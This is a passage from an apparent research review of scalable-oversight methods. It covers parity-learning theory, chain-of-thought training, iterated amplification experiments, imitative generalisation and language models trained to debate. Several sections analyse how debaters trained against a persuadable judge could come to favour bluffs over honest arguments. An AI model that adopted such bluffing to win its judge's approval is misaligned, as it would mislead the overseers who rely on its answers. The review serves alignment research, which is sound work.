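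The bound assumes that training finds a solution that fits the data and is no steeper than a hand-built network, with weights no larger. The trained networks met this condition easily, with steepness and weights both about a hundred times smaller than the hand-built network's. For ten two-bit parities on 20-bit strings, the bound becomes informative at 8,192 examples, but only if one of its terms is measured. With a proven limit on that term instead, the bound needs about two billion examples, roughly 2,000 times the number of different 20-bit strings.

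The bound also assumes that the network fits its training data, which was the harder part in practice. Lintilhac and Shaikh could get training to converge only on parities of up to five bits, and five-bit parities took many times longer than smaller ones. When training failed on a five-bit function, they replaced it with another, so their results somewhat understate the difficulty. Batches of more than 256 examples made convergence less likely.

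### Data that give the subset away

Most of these experiments use strings in which every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. This matters because other distributions can reveal which bits determine the parity, as *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) explains, citing a 2020 proof by Daniely and Malach.

In the example of the lamp with 50 switches, suppose each switch is down 90% of the time instead of half the time. Each of the ten connected switches now has a correlation of about 0.08 with the lamp, while the other forty have none. Several thousand examples are enough to tell the two groups apart, whereas a single gradient step needed about ten billion before. A debater that knows only nine of the ten connected switches also gets partial credit, because it can assume the tenth is down and win 90% of its debates instead of half.

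A network trained on such data could then be tested on switches in completely random positions. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that a class of functions can be learnable under some training distribution but not when the training and test distributions are the same. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, call this kind of helpful mismatch "positive distribution shift" and use it to train feedforward networks on hard parities.

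The order of the examples can also help. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) describes an earlier proof that a two-layer network needs less time and fewer examples if it first trains on strings in which few bits differ from the default. Paren tried a cruder curriculum, training a transformer first on 8,000 examples and then on all 80,000. The best of the three schedules tested spent 90% of the training time on the smaller set.

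*The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) reports that stochastic gradient descent efficiently learns functions of *k* bits when the examples come from a random walk, where each string differs from the previous one in at most one bit. In the lamp example, this means flipping one switch at a time and watching the lamp. Another method requires a teacher network that already knows the parity. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction* (2025) trains a student's hidden layer to match the teacher's before training the student on the final answers.

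Something similar might work for debate. Developers could have the judge rule on a question and then on copies of it with one fact changed, which would show the debaters which facts matter. But in the parity experiments, the researchers knew what kind of function they wanted the network to learn. Developers who don't know the honest strategy would find it harder to tell whether a set of easy questions leads towards it or towards a strategy that works only on easy questions.

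### Wrong labels and easier rules

Parity training can succeed with many wrong labels if the errors are random. Barak and colleagues flipped up to 49% of the labels on a parity of three bits out of 50, and a two-layer network still learned the right subset. This rules out the idea that the network was using Gaussian elimination, which a single wrong label can ruin. Flipping 49% of the labels shrinks the useful part of the gradient to a fiftieth of its size but doesn't change its direction. By the usual statistical estimate, training then needs about 2,500 times as many examples, but the correct rule still scores best.

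That last condition can fail when errors depend on the content of the question. Suppose the true answer is yes exactly when three facts all hold, and each holds half the time. Each fact has a 30% chance of being reversed in the network's input, but the labels are correct. Applying the true rule to that input gives the right answer 83.6% of the time, while always answering no is right 87.5% of the time, so successful training would produce the wrong rule.

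In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 3,200 random functions of five to eight bits. The networks typically came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs but did not learn the true function. The researchers also built a case in which the true rule and a simpler wrong one scored almost equally well, and the transformers settled on the simpler one. Adding a penalty on simple solutions let them find the true rule, but only when the penalty's strength was within a narrow range.

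The same transformers could learn a parity of four bits out of 20 from noisy inputs. Parity is unusual because the true rule remains the best predictor even when some input bits are wrong, so success on noisy parities probably makes training with a fallible judge look safer than it is.

Paren added shortcuts to the data directly. One parity always matched the label, and five smaller ones each matched it 60% of the time. If the five err independently, their majority vote is right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both feedforward networks and transformers fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they generally failed to use the reliable parity when it covered ten or more bits. With fresh examples, the feedforward networks improved, but the transformers often did worse.

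These networks all started from random weights. Pretraining might make the reliable rule easier to find, but a pretrained debater would also have learned a great deal about what people find convincing, which would give it many more shortcuts than Paren's networks had.

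## Proofs and experiments on parity with intermediate steps

Networks trained only on final answers learn parities of a few bits and almost no others. They do far better when they also write out intermediate results, called a chain of thought. This helps because anyone who knows the relevant bits can split a long parity into two-bit parities, which networks learn easily by gradient training.

For debate, it matters where the intermediate steps come from. Developers can supply them by giving the model the correct steps or hints about them. The model can also sample them, if it already writes the right steps occasionally and training makes them more common. Or training can lead the model to invent steps that it was never shown and did not write before. Most of the positive results on parity involve supplied steps, but developers may have no correct steps to supply for a question that people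 can't answer.

### Four relevant bits out of eight

Take a string of eight bits in which bits 1, 3, 6 and 8 determine the answer. The network extends the string with three more entries:

- Entry 9 is the parity of bits 1 and 3.
- Entry 10 is the parity of bits 6 and 8.
- Entry 11 is the parity of entries 9 and 10, which is the answer.

In the string 10110011, bits 1 and 3 are both 1, so entry 9 is 0. Bits 6 and 8 differ, so entry 10 is 1. Entries 9 and 10 differ, so the answer is 1. These steps form a tree with the four relevant bits at the bottom and the answer at the top. Computing the parity of *k* bits this way takes *k* − 1 steps, arranged in log<sub>2</sub> *k* levels if *k* is a power of two.

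Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, analyse a transformer small enough to show easily where the gradient comes from. With 0 written as +1 and 1 as −1, the parity of two bits is their product. To produce an entry, the network takes a weighted average of earlier entries and writes +1 with probability equal to the square of that average. If it puts half of its attention on each of the two correct bits, it computes their parity exactly. When the bits are equal, the average is +1 or −1, so its square is 1 and the network writes +1. When they differ, the average and its square are 0, so the network writes −1.

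At the start, the network spreads its attention evenly over all eight bits. The square of that average contains the product of every pair of bits, including bits 1 and 3, so it is slightly correlated with the correct entry 9. The square contains no product of four bits, so a network that had to give the final answer in one such step would get a gradient of exactly zero.

The table shows the gradient on entry 9's attention to each bit when a correct result earns +1 and a wrong one earns −1. In the second row, the network still writes entries 9 and 10 and multiplies them correctly, but only the final answer earns a reward.

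| What earns the reward | Bits 1 and 3 | Bits 6 and 8 | The other four bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 9 itself | +3/64 | −1/64 | −1/64 |
| The final answer | +3/512 | +3/512 | −3/512 |

Rewarding entry 9 picks out the right pair immediately. Rewarding the final answer pushes towards that pair only an eighth as strongly. It also pushes entries 9 and 10 equally towards all four relevant bits, so which entry takes which pair would be left to chance. The final-answer signal fades very quickly as more bits become relevant, while the signal for a single step is about 4/*n*² for strings of *n* bits, however many of them are relevant.

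### A reward for every step

Lyu and colleagues credit the idea of splitting parity into two-bit tasks to Wies, Levine and Shashua, who used it in 2022 to train sequence models on supplied steps. In 2024, Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single update if training shows it the correct earlier steps whenever it produces the next one. They also proved a version of the hardness result for training without steps.

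Lyu and colleagues extended this to reinforcement learning. Their network samples its own chain, and each entry earns a reward if it is the correct product of the two entries it should depend on. One large update is then enough. In the eight-bit example, a learning rate of 3 raises entry 9's attention to each of its two bits from 12.5% to 49.6%. The proof uses exact average gradients, so it doesn't establish how many examples a real run would need.

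How fast the network learns depends on how the judge scores each step. In this version, the reward compares entry 11 with the product of the network's own entries 9 and 10, even if those are wrong, so every step gets useful feedback from the beginning. If training instead compares each entry with a fixed correct chain while the network works from its own earlier entries, entry 11 can't improve until entries 9 and 10 are right, and the network learns one level per update. By this analysis, a debate judge who checks whether a step follows from the previous ones would teach faster than one who checks only whether its conclusion is true.

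The paper proves that the variance bound for parity still applies when training rewards only the final answer. Writing intermediate steps does not let a network avoid this bound if nothing in its training or starting weights favours the correct steps.

But the encouraging theorem depends on a lot of outside knowledge. To reward entry 9, the judge must already know that it should be the parity of bits 1 and 3, and therefore which bits count. The network's attention is also restricted in advance so that each level reads only the level below. Lyu and colleagues describe this as a stand-in for what pretraining would provide. They show that a looser restriction also works, where the network can attend to the whole input and adds one relevant bit at a time. But the reward still encodes the correct order for adding the bits.

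Giving a model room to write does not replace training it on correct steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that small transformers trained on written-out chains computed the parity of whole strings perfectly at every length from 8 to 256 bits. Other models, which either answered immediately or had the same number of positions filled with a meaningless token, reached 66% accuracy on 8 bits and 50% on anything longer when the final answer was their only training target. When training gave models without a chain the running parity as a target along the way, they learned parity in 15 of 18 runs, so these networks could represent the solution and lacked only the guidance to find it.

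Lintilhac and Shaikh reach a similar conclusion about errors on new inputs. Their error bound for the parity of a whole string grows linearly with the string's length with a chain of thought and exponentially without one. Like their bound for sums of parities, this bound assumes that training finds a suitable solution.

### Taking the steps away again

Once a network has learned from supplied steps, further training can teach it to work without them. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, begin training with the whole tree of steps visible. At each later stage they blank out the lowest remaining level, which the network must then compute internally. For 16-bit parity this takes four stages, while the usual method of removing one step at a time would take 15.

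They prove that one update per stage is enough if each batch has somewhat more than *n*² examples. The useful part of each gradient is about 1/*n*² in size, and a batch that large keeps the noise below it. In their experiment, a four-layer transformer learned the parity of 16 bits out of 30, with 500 updates per stage on batches of 500. By the end it gave the right answer on every held-out string without writing any steps. There are about 145 million ways to choose 16 bits out of 30 but only 435 ways to choose a pair, which gives some idea of how much the supplied tree simplifies the search.

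The design of this network also made training considerably easier. Fixed gates, set according to the tree, determine which layer computes which level, and training adjusts only the attention. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis and colleagues trained another simplified transformer on parities of nine bits out of 20, removing one step at a time and moving on whenever the loss fell below a threshold. The attention gradually settled on the nine relevant bits.

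Amplification is similar, since the model learns to give directly an answer that a person reached through subquestions. The parity results suggest that this final step of learning can be fairly easy, as long as the subquestions were the right ones. They also mean that a trained network may compute an answer through steps that no longer appear in its output.

### Showing part of the solution

Developers may have worked solutions without being able to score every step. Amani and colleagues studied this case with a task called chain-of-parities. For each bit of a 16-bit input, the model writes a free bit, which may be 0 or 1, followed by a check bit. The check bit must be the parity of the input bit, the free bit and the previous check bit. A fully correct output earns a reward of 1, and an output of the right length with any error earns 0.1.

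A model that has learned only the format gets each check bit right half the time, so it produces a fully correct output about once in 65,536 attempts. Amani and colleagues first trained Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on 1,024 worked solutions, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. The average reward stayed at 0.1, the reward for correct formatting alone.

Their alternative, AdaBack, shows the model the beginning of a worked solution and rewards it for completing the rest correctly. When almost all of the solution is visible, the model has to write only the last pair of bits and succeeds about half the time. AdaBack then adjusts how much it reveals for each example separately, showing more of the solution on the next attempt if the model's average reward on that example falls below a threshold and less otherwise. The model learned the task in under 700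 iterations. An earlier method that also revealed partial solutions, but did not adapt to the model's progress, reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

It's surprising that the supervised stage was not enough, since it had shown the model complete, correct solutions. Amani and colleagues explain that each check bit is a parity of three bits, and that the number of examples needed to learn one from fixed data grows roughly with the square of the string's length. During reinforcement learning, the model can try both values of the free bit after the same beginning and find that the check bit has to flip when the free bit does. That leaves only a parity of two bits to learn. The explanation is plausible, though the growth rate does not prove that 1,024 examples are too few for 16 bits. It also gives a reason why trial and error can add something to imitation.

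AdaBack solved some mathematics problems that reinforcement learning alone could not. It did not help instruction-tuned models or models whose pretraining had covered most of the problem types.

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result about such schedules in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*. Their base model builds a chain by choosing the next relevant bit at random, and a verifier checks only whether the result is right. The probability of a correct chain falls exponentially with its length. Suppose each choice is an independent one-in-50 guess. Guessing ten bits correctly at once would take around 10<sup>17</sup> attempts. If training instead learns each choice correctly before moving to the next, the ten stages take around 500 attempts in total, because the attempts for each stage are added instead of multiplied.

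Bu and colleagues allow two kinds of schedule. One reveals a correct beginning of the chain and gradually shortens it, like AdaBack. The other starts with short problems and lengthens them, for example from the parity of the first relevant bit to the parity of the first two, and so on. In both, the verifier never scores a step within a chain, but developers still supply the decomposition. They need correct beginnings for the first schedule, and the answers to the specific shorter parities that lead to the full one for the second.

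The proof also assumes that the base model gives every permitted next choice a similar probability. A language model might give the right next step almost no probability, and then even a single stage would be slow.

### Steps the model already writes now and then

Reinforcement learning needs no teacher if the model already produces the right chain of intermediate steps often enough. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) created this situation in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* by pretraining models to compute the parity of all the bits in a string. A fraction *p* of the pretraining examples included the running parity after each bit, and the rest gave only the answer.

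Pretraining on such data teaches a network to imitate the mixture. It learns the chains easily but never learns to compute the answer without one, so it writes a correct chain with probability *p* and otherwise guesses, which makes its accuracy (1 + *p*)/2. If a user always takes the most probable next symbol instead of sampling, the network skips the chain whenever *p* is below 1/3, and its accuracy is 50%. With 50 bits and chains in a quarter of the examples, the network was still guessing after nearly 13 million examples.

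Rewarding correct final answers changes this almost immediately. In the simplest version of the method, training continues only on the responses that turned out to be right. All of the chains survive, but only half of the guesses do, so the new share of chains is

*p*′ = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

which doubles the odds of a chain in every round. Starting from *p* = 0.25, one round gives 0.4, which is already above the threshold. From one response in a hundred it takes six rounds, and from one in a million it takes 19, although the first of those rounds would need millions of samples to contain any chains at all.

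In the experiments, reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer raised the network's accuracy from chance to 100% after relatively few examples, while its typical response grew from one symbol to 50. The corresponding theorem covers a simpler linear model, with a reward given only if every step in the response is correct. These results don't contradict the hardness proofs, because pretraining had already put information about the target into the weights.

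The chains must also be learnable. Tsilivis and colleagues ran a similar experiment on multiplying seven-digit numbers, in which a tenth of the examples included written-out working. None of their three networks learned the working during pretraining, so reinforcement learning had nothing to amplify. On parity, starting reinforcement learning too early sometimes produced longer responses that were still wrong.

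The doubling depends on how badly the alternative performs. A guess about a parity wins half the time, but a bluff in front of a persuadable judge may do much better. Suppose an honest argument wins 90% of debates and a bluff wins 80%. The odds of honesty then grow by 12.5% per round, and honesty takes 34 rounds instead of six to rise from one debate in a hundred to one in three. If the bluff wins more often than the honest argument, honesty becomes rarer each round.

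A model can also apply steps it learned from a teacher to longer problems. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, studied tasks that require tracking a changing state, such as the order of objects after a series of swaps. They supplied steps only for short problems. The trained model could solve problems about twice as long, and training it on its own solutions to those doubled the length again. They prove that this can continue up to the longest problems in their setting. It works because a longer problem needs more steps but no new kind of step.

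### How close training comes to inventing steps

No result here shows a network learning the parity tree from final answers alone. The closest result is for a different task. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, gave a small transformer the links of two separate chains of points, all listed in jumbled order. Given a starting point, the model has to name the end of the chain that contains it. It can write any number of points before answering, and it earns a reward only if its final answer is correct.

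Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can answer such questions in one step for chains of every length. A transformer that writes out points along the way can follow the links forward to the end. But it could also move back and forth along the right chain for a very long time and get the same reward. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training finds the direct route under two main conditions. The untrained model must already be somewhat more likely to step forward than backward, and enough of the training questions must start close to the end of a chain.

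On long questions, an untrained model makes many moves before it reaches an end, and at some point it almost certainly jumps to the other chain. After that, both ends are equally likely, so one good step at the beginning barely affects the reward. Easy questions help because a single forward step close to the end often decides the outcome. Without them, the model's behaviour stays practically unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the chains. The lamp problem has the same difficulty, but here easy questions solve it without anyone having to show the model a correct path.

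The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, on systems of arithmetic equations where each variable depends on others. The model was tested on problems of difficulty 15 after reinforcement learning on final answers.

| Difficulty of the training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

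Training on very easy problems alone also failed. In a simpler version of the task, 98 of the 100 correct solutions examined traced the chain of variables backwards and then computed the values forwards, although no reward was given specifically for doing so. This is good evidence that outcome rewards can select an orderly procedure.

It is weaker evidence of invention. The small transformer can write only points from the question, its input lists every correct step as a link, and it is biased toward the right direction from the start. Training makes it reliably repeat a step it already takes fairly often. The language model's training data surely included examples of people solving equations. In the parity tree, by contrast, nothing in the input suggests that bits 1 and 3 should be paired.

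### What a judge can teach by checking steps

Many debate protocols have the judge check a single disputed step, so these results seem favourable to them. Feedback on steps also helps outside parity. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments by Uesato and others in which models solving mathematics problems needed feedback on their steps to keep their reasoning errors low. However, the judge in the parity theorems does two jobs, and a debate judge may be able to do only one.

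Confirming that a step is correct is different from confirming that it is relevant. In the example of the lamp with 50 switches, ten of which are connected, a debater might state that switches 4 and 17 are in opposite positions. The judge can confirm this by looking, but will not learn whether either switch is connected to the lamp. A debater could therefore pass every check of the arithmetic by correctly computing the parity of ten wrong switches. If switch 4 is not connected, the reward in Lyu and colleagues' theorem would reject it, but only because the reward's designer knows the wiring. A debate judge could find out by flipping switches, but only if a debater proposes the test.

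Debate protocols differ in who provides the decomposition. In the debate about the sum of a list, the protocol provides it by requiring the list to be split in half. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, the debater who answers the question chooses the subclaims, and the guarantees for an honest debater assume that it can choose suitable ones. The debater would then have to find those subclaims during training, by sampling or inventing them. In amplification, a person can provide the decomposition, at least at first.

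Step-by-step checking helps most when a nearly random policy still proposes a right step often enough. There are only 28 pairs to try for the eight-bit string, and 1,225 for 50 switches. An argument in ordinary language has no such short list of next claims. If a useful subclaim appears in one debate out of a thousand, and the judge can recognise it, training can reinforce it and it can quickly become more common. But checking steps, even perfectly, gives no more guidance towards a claim that no debater ever makes than checking only final answers does.

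## Experiments that train by iterated amplification

In amplification, a person can supply the subquestions, so the model doesn't have to discover them by trial and error. It still has to learn the answers from targets that earlier versions of itself helped produce. Christiano and colleagues tested this in 2018 on five small algorithmic problems.

### Five puzzles and a scripted overseer

A short program played the part of the human H. It could split each question into smaller ones, combine the replies and look up single facts, and the lookups were always correct. The model X received all the facts at once (for example, a list of links between points) and had to answer questions about them directly.

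| Task | Question | How H splits it | Questions to H in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after *k* identical shuffles? | Do half the shuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Look up the definition, then evaluate the two variables in it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of all table entries that match a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
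| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains this point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another along one-way links? | Find the first point on the way, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

Four processes ran in parallel. H answered a few questions with X's help, and the researchers recorded every decision H made. A second network, H′, learned to predict those decisions. H′ and X answered many more questions together, and X trained on their answers. An averaged copy of X's recent weights answered the subquestions, because early experiments suggested that this made training more stable.

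Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with supervised learning on the true answers. It took about twice as much computation per question because it generated its own targets. But it needed far less supervision, using only 6,000 to 24,000 questions to H, depending on the task, while supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers.

Three features of the set-up made learning easier. First, training began with problems of size 8 and moved towards size 64, with the size increasing whenever X matched at least 85% of its targets. Supervised learning needed a curriculum too. The 85% rule can be applied without knowing the true answers, but a network that copied wrong targets would also pass. Second, Christiano and colleagues chose the training questions so that every subquestion H might ask was reasonably common among them. If H relied on a kind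 of question that X never trained on, training would not teach X to answer it well. Third, a program took the place of a person, so the experiments could not show whether people can split real questions, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

Shortest path differs slightly from the other tasks because H asks X for the first point on the way to produce a better answer to that same question. H gets one suggestion from X and another from either X or a random link, asks how far each is from the destination, and keeps the closer one. This small search depends on good steps coming up by chance. With 64 points and 128 links, a point has two outgoing links on average, so a random suggestion is often right.

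### One question through a round of training

Take a shuffle of eight items that moves the item in place 1 to place 3, and then on through places 6, 2, 5, 8, 7 and 4 before it returns to 1. The question is where the item in place 1 ends up after 13 shuffles. H splits 13 into six, six and one:

1. H asks X where place 1 leads after six shuffles. X answers 7.
2. H asks X where place 7 leads after six shuffles. X answers 5.
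3. H looks up where one shuffle sends place 5, and finds 8.

X then trains to answer 8 immediately when it sees the original question.

While X is still guessing, the target for 13 shuffles is right only one time in eight. For two or three shuffles H needs only lookups, so those targets are correct from the beginning and X learns them first. Once X has learned them, the targets for four to seven shuffles become reliable, then those for eight to 15, and so on. The full task goes up to 63 shuffles, which takes five of these levels.

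Now suppose X wrongly answers that place 1 leads to place 4 after six shuffles. H then asks where place 4 leads, X correctly answers 8, and the lookup gives 7. H followed its procedure, but X will now train on a wrong answer. Only a second mistake that happened to cancel the first could make the final answer correct, because a shuffle never sends two places to the same place.

If X fails to reproduce its target in a fraction ε of cases, and all errors are independent, then its accuracy at level *d* is

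(1 − ε)<sup>2<sup>*d*</sup> − 1</sup>

because the two subanswers must both be right, each of them depends on two more, and X can make a new error at every point in this tree.

| Levels | Accuracy with 1% error per step | Accuracy with 0.1% error per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 93% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 73% | 97% |
| 10 | close to 0% | 36% |

In the actual experiment, the losses in accuracy were small. At each level, H′ and X together were slightly less accurate than X had been one level down, and X alone was less accurate than H′ and X together. But the tree had only five levels, and an argument of ten levels would need a far lower error rate, or some way to catch errors before X learns them.

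### Errors over many rounds

The formula is too pessimistic when wrong targets are scattered, because a network that sees many similar questions may learn the rule behind the correct majority and ignore the errors. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) tested the limits of this effect without an overseer to split the questions. A small transformer learned from correct solutions to short problems, solved slightly longer ones, trained on its own solutions, and repeated the process.

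On addition with the digits written in reverse order, a model that started with sums of up to 16 digits reached 100 digits with near-perfect accuracy. If accuracy had fallen by a relative 1% with each of the 84 extra digits, it would have ended at 43%. The same method failed on multiplication. The training data included the intermediate steps for numbers of up to five digits, but after seven rounds the model got only 13.7% of six-digit by six-digit problems right.

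Two filters fixed this without using any true answers. Most of the wrong solutions had left out steps, so Lee and colleagues discarded solutions that were much shorter than the longest one in the batch. They also trained five models from different random starts and kept only solutions on which at least four agreed. On five-digit by six-digit problems, the models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the solutions that passed the vote were correct. With both filters, the models reached near-perfect accuracy on problems up to nine digits by nine digits.

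Lee and colleagues also planted errors in the reverse-addition data. The model tolerated them up to a threshold, beyond which its accuracy on longer problems fell sharply. Errors that resembled the model's own, such as a dropped digit near the end, did more harm than random numbers. Models given errors after 20 rounds withstood more of them than models given errors after five. Further training made a model more likely to repeat its own earlier wrong answers, even as the model improved on longer problems.

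This is fairly encouraging for amplification, but voting removes only errors that differ between models. Models that learn from the same overseer could easily share a misconception, particularly if it sounds convincing.

### One pass for a whole tree

X might be unable to learn even perfect targets. It has to learn only one more level of the tree in each round, but by the end a single network has to do the computation of all the levels. If every question splits into ten subquestions, ten levels of splitting produce ten billion questions at the bottom. X's number of layers doesn't change during training, so it can succeed only if the computation has a shortcut.

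Repeated shuffles have a shortcut. One layer of the network could work out where two shuffles send every item, the next could apply that result to itself to get four, and five layers would be enough for 32. X could learn such a shortcut without being told about it. Christiano and colleagues expected that a trained agent would generally not follow the overseer's procedure, and might treat the problem as a whole. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) likewise describes the tasks as having a direct algorithm, whereas assembling the answer piece by piece would take exponentially more work.

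Supervised learning from true answers worked on all five tasks, so the network could learn to answer each in one pass. The comparison with supervised learning therefore shows only that targets the model helps to make can replace true ones when the direct answer is learnable. None of the tasks combined easy subquestions with a direct answer that the network couldn't learn.

A small change to wildcard search might produce a task that is easy to decompose but hard for X to learn. Suppose the question is whether the sum is odd or even. H can split it exactly as before and combine the two replies just as easily, but X must now compute a parity over as many as 64 table entries, which is much harder for a transformer than a sum. Training on the smaller questions might still help X learn the parity, as gradually removing written steps did for 16-bit parity. So neither a good decomposition nor the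 proofs that training is hard without one establish whether X can learn the answers.

Results on arithmetic are mixed. Lee and colleagues report that models trained on multiplication without intermediate steps generalise so poorly to longer numbers that self-improvement becomes infeasible. They also describe earlier work on addition by Zhang and Parkes (2023) that is closer to amplification. In each round, the model solved sums with written steps and then trained to give the answers without them. It started with six-digit examples and progressed to 24-digit sums.

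Developers today could avoid part of the problem by letting the final model write out its reasoning, which the 2018 network could not do. This would give the model more computation for each answer, but a tree with ten billion questions is far too large to write out, so the model would still need to compress most of it.

### Whether hard questions come apart

Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, doubted that the decomposition exists for the questions that matter. His example was a group of agents that each work for one day, know arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that relies on advanced calculus and has no everyday analogy. They might do it by carrying out a program that none of them understands, but then their good intentions would not influence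 the result.

Christiano replied that they disagreed about how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and proposed running experiments on simple tasks where their intuitions differed. He agreed that aligned agents can jointly carry out a harmful search, and said that amplification works only if it improves capability without such a search. The 2018 paper adds that a decomposition need not be efficient, because X can learn from ten copies of itself even if together they do only 10% better than one does alone.

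That standard is low, but it leaves out what X loses in learning. If working together improves performance by 10% and imitation then loses 5% of the result, each round gains 4.5% and performance doubles in about 16 rounds. If imitation loses a little over 9%, progress stops, however good the subquestions are.

Yudkowsky also objected that imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. Playing Go indistinguishably from a particular master, for example, is harder than beating him. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible and said his approach did not depend on it. He hoped that a smarter overseer, with some insight into how the weaker agent thinks, would notice harmful side effects, and that developers could separately search for situations in which the agent behaves badly. He called both hard problems. Both safeguards would also have to work in every round, because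 each new overseer is built from the agent trained in the previous round.

### Recent training with subquestions

Several recent methods have a language model split problems into easier ones, but most still need a source of correct answers, which amplification was meant to do without. In *LADDER* (2025), a model writes easier variants of a hard problem, then easier variants of those, until it reaches problems it can reliably solve. It then trains on the variants by reinforcement learning, and is rewarded when a program confirms its answers. *LADDER* uses the variants as practice and doesn't combine their answers into an answer to the original problem.

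*VERIFY-RL* (2026) argues that the variants are not guaranteed to have the mathematical properties that would make them useful steps towards the hard problem. For checkable mathematics, a bad variant mostly wastes computation, since the reward still depends on a correct answer. In amplification, a bad subquestion would do more damage, because its answer is used to build the training target.

*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to the original loop. It trains one model to split questions into subquestions, which serve as hints for a second model. When the second model's own attempts at a question fail, an extra training term teaches it to respond without the hints as it would with them. As in amplification, the model learns from a decomposition that it will not see later, but here every training question has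 a known answer.

Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) describes four open large language models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, trained by a method the company calls "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". The company says the model repeatedly internalises its own reasoning process, so that it relies less on a long search when it answers. It also reports that the largest model matched or exceeded the DeepSeek models of the time. This suggests that self-distillation is practical at scale, but a ranking against other companies' models does not show how much self-distillation contributed. The ranking also measures capability, whereas the safety case for amplification rests on an overseer whose judgement defines the right answer.

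### Knowledge that comes from data

Some judgements are hard to split into subquestions because they rest on exposure to many examples. A vision model may recognise a husky even if no chain of subquestions leads to that answer. If developers train a model only on questions that people can answer, it may learn to give the answer a person would give, even when it has the information to give a better one.

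Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains a proposal by Christiano for such cases. Suppose the labellers know dogs but not the names of breeds. They have one set of labelled photos, in which every husky stands on snow, and an unlabelled set in which some huskies stand on grass. A network trained on the first set may learn that white pixels at the bottom of the picture mean "husky". The proposal is to search for written instructions *z* that maximise

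log prior(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*)

The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions. The second adds up, over all the labelled photos *x*, how probable the correct label *y* would seem to a person who believed the instructions. Models learn to predict both kinds of judgement, so the search need not consult a person each time. People then use the best instructions to label some of the new photos, and a final model learns from those labels. A sensible description and the snow rule fit the old photos equally well, but people find the description far more plausible, so it scores higher.

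The snow rule can still win if it fits the labels slightly better. Suppose people consider the sensible description 10,000 times as plausible, but the snow rule gives each correct label a probability of 99% instead of 98%. Over 1,000 photos, that small advantage multiplies to a factor of more than 25,000, which outweighs the difference in plausibility. Better instructions would be "a husky is a wolf-like dog, and whoever took these photos usually took them on snow." They would fit as well as the snow rule and remain plausible, but the search has to find them.

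Finding the instructions is the hard part. Text has no gradient to follow, and the instructions could be enormously long if they had to contain everything a vision model has learned. Barnes suggests that people could propose hypotheses and a model could learn to imitate their proposals, which would narrow the search to the kinds of ideas people have. Amplification or debate could help people use instructions too long to read. Barnes calls the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and a later review, *Notes on Learning the Prior*, says it would be "an understatement" to say that some details still needed working out.

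Barnes also considers replacing the text with a neural network whose parts have written labels, such as "this neuron detects dog ears". Gradient descent could then adjust the weights, and people would not have to describe edges and textures in words. But a network that detects snow and is labeled "husky detector" would do just as well on the old photos. People would have to notice that the ears, tail and coat don't influence its output. For a network that predicts how proteins fold, they might not know which influences to expect.

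## Language models trained to debate

Debaters, unlike the models in amplification, have to come up with their own arguments, and they learn only from a judge's verdict. Several groups have trained language models this way. They used questions with known answers and hid the answers from the judge, to check whether models that win more debates also become more truthful.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

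*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success, after an attempt in 2023 brought no significant gain. Two copies of Llama3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, debated multiple-choice questions about a short story. In each debate, one copy had to defend the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages of the story the debaters quoted.

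During training, the model wrote two versions of each speech, and the debate continued from each one to a separate verdict. The update then favoured the version that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The finished model won 67% of its debates against other versions of the model from the same training run, up from 31% at the start, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. The debaters also learned to quote almost twice as much of the story. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not make the judge more accurate, and that model quoted less and repeated itself more.

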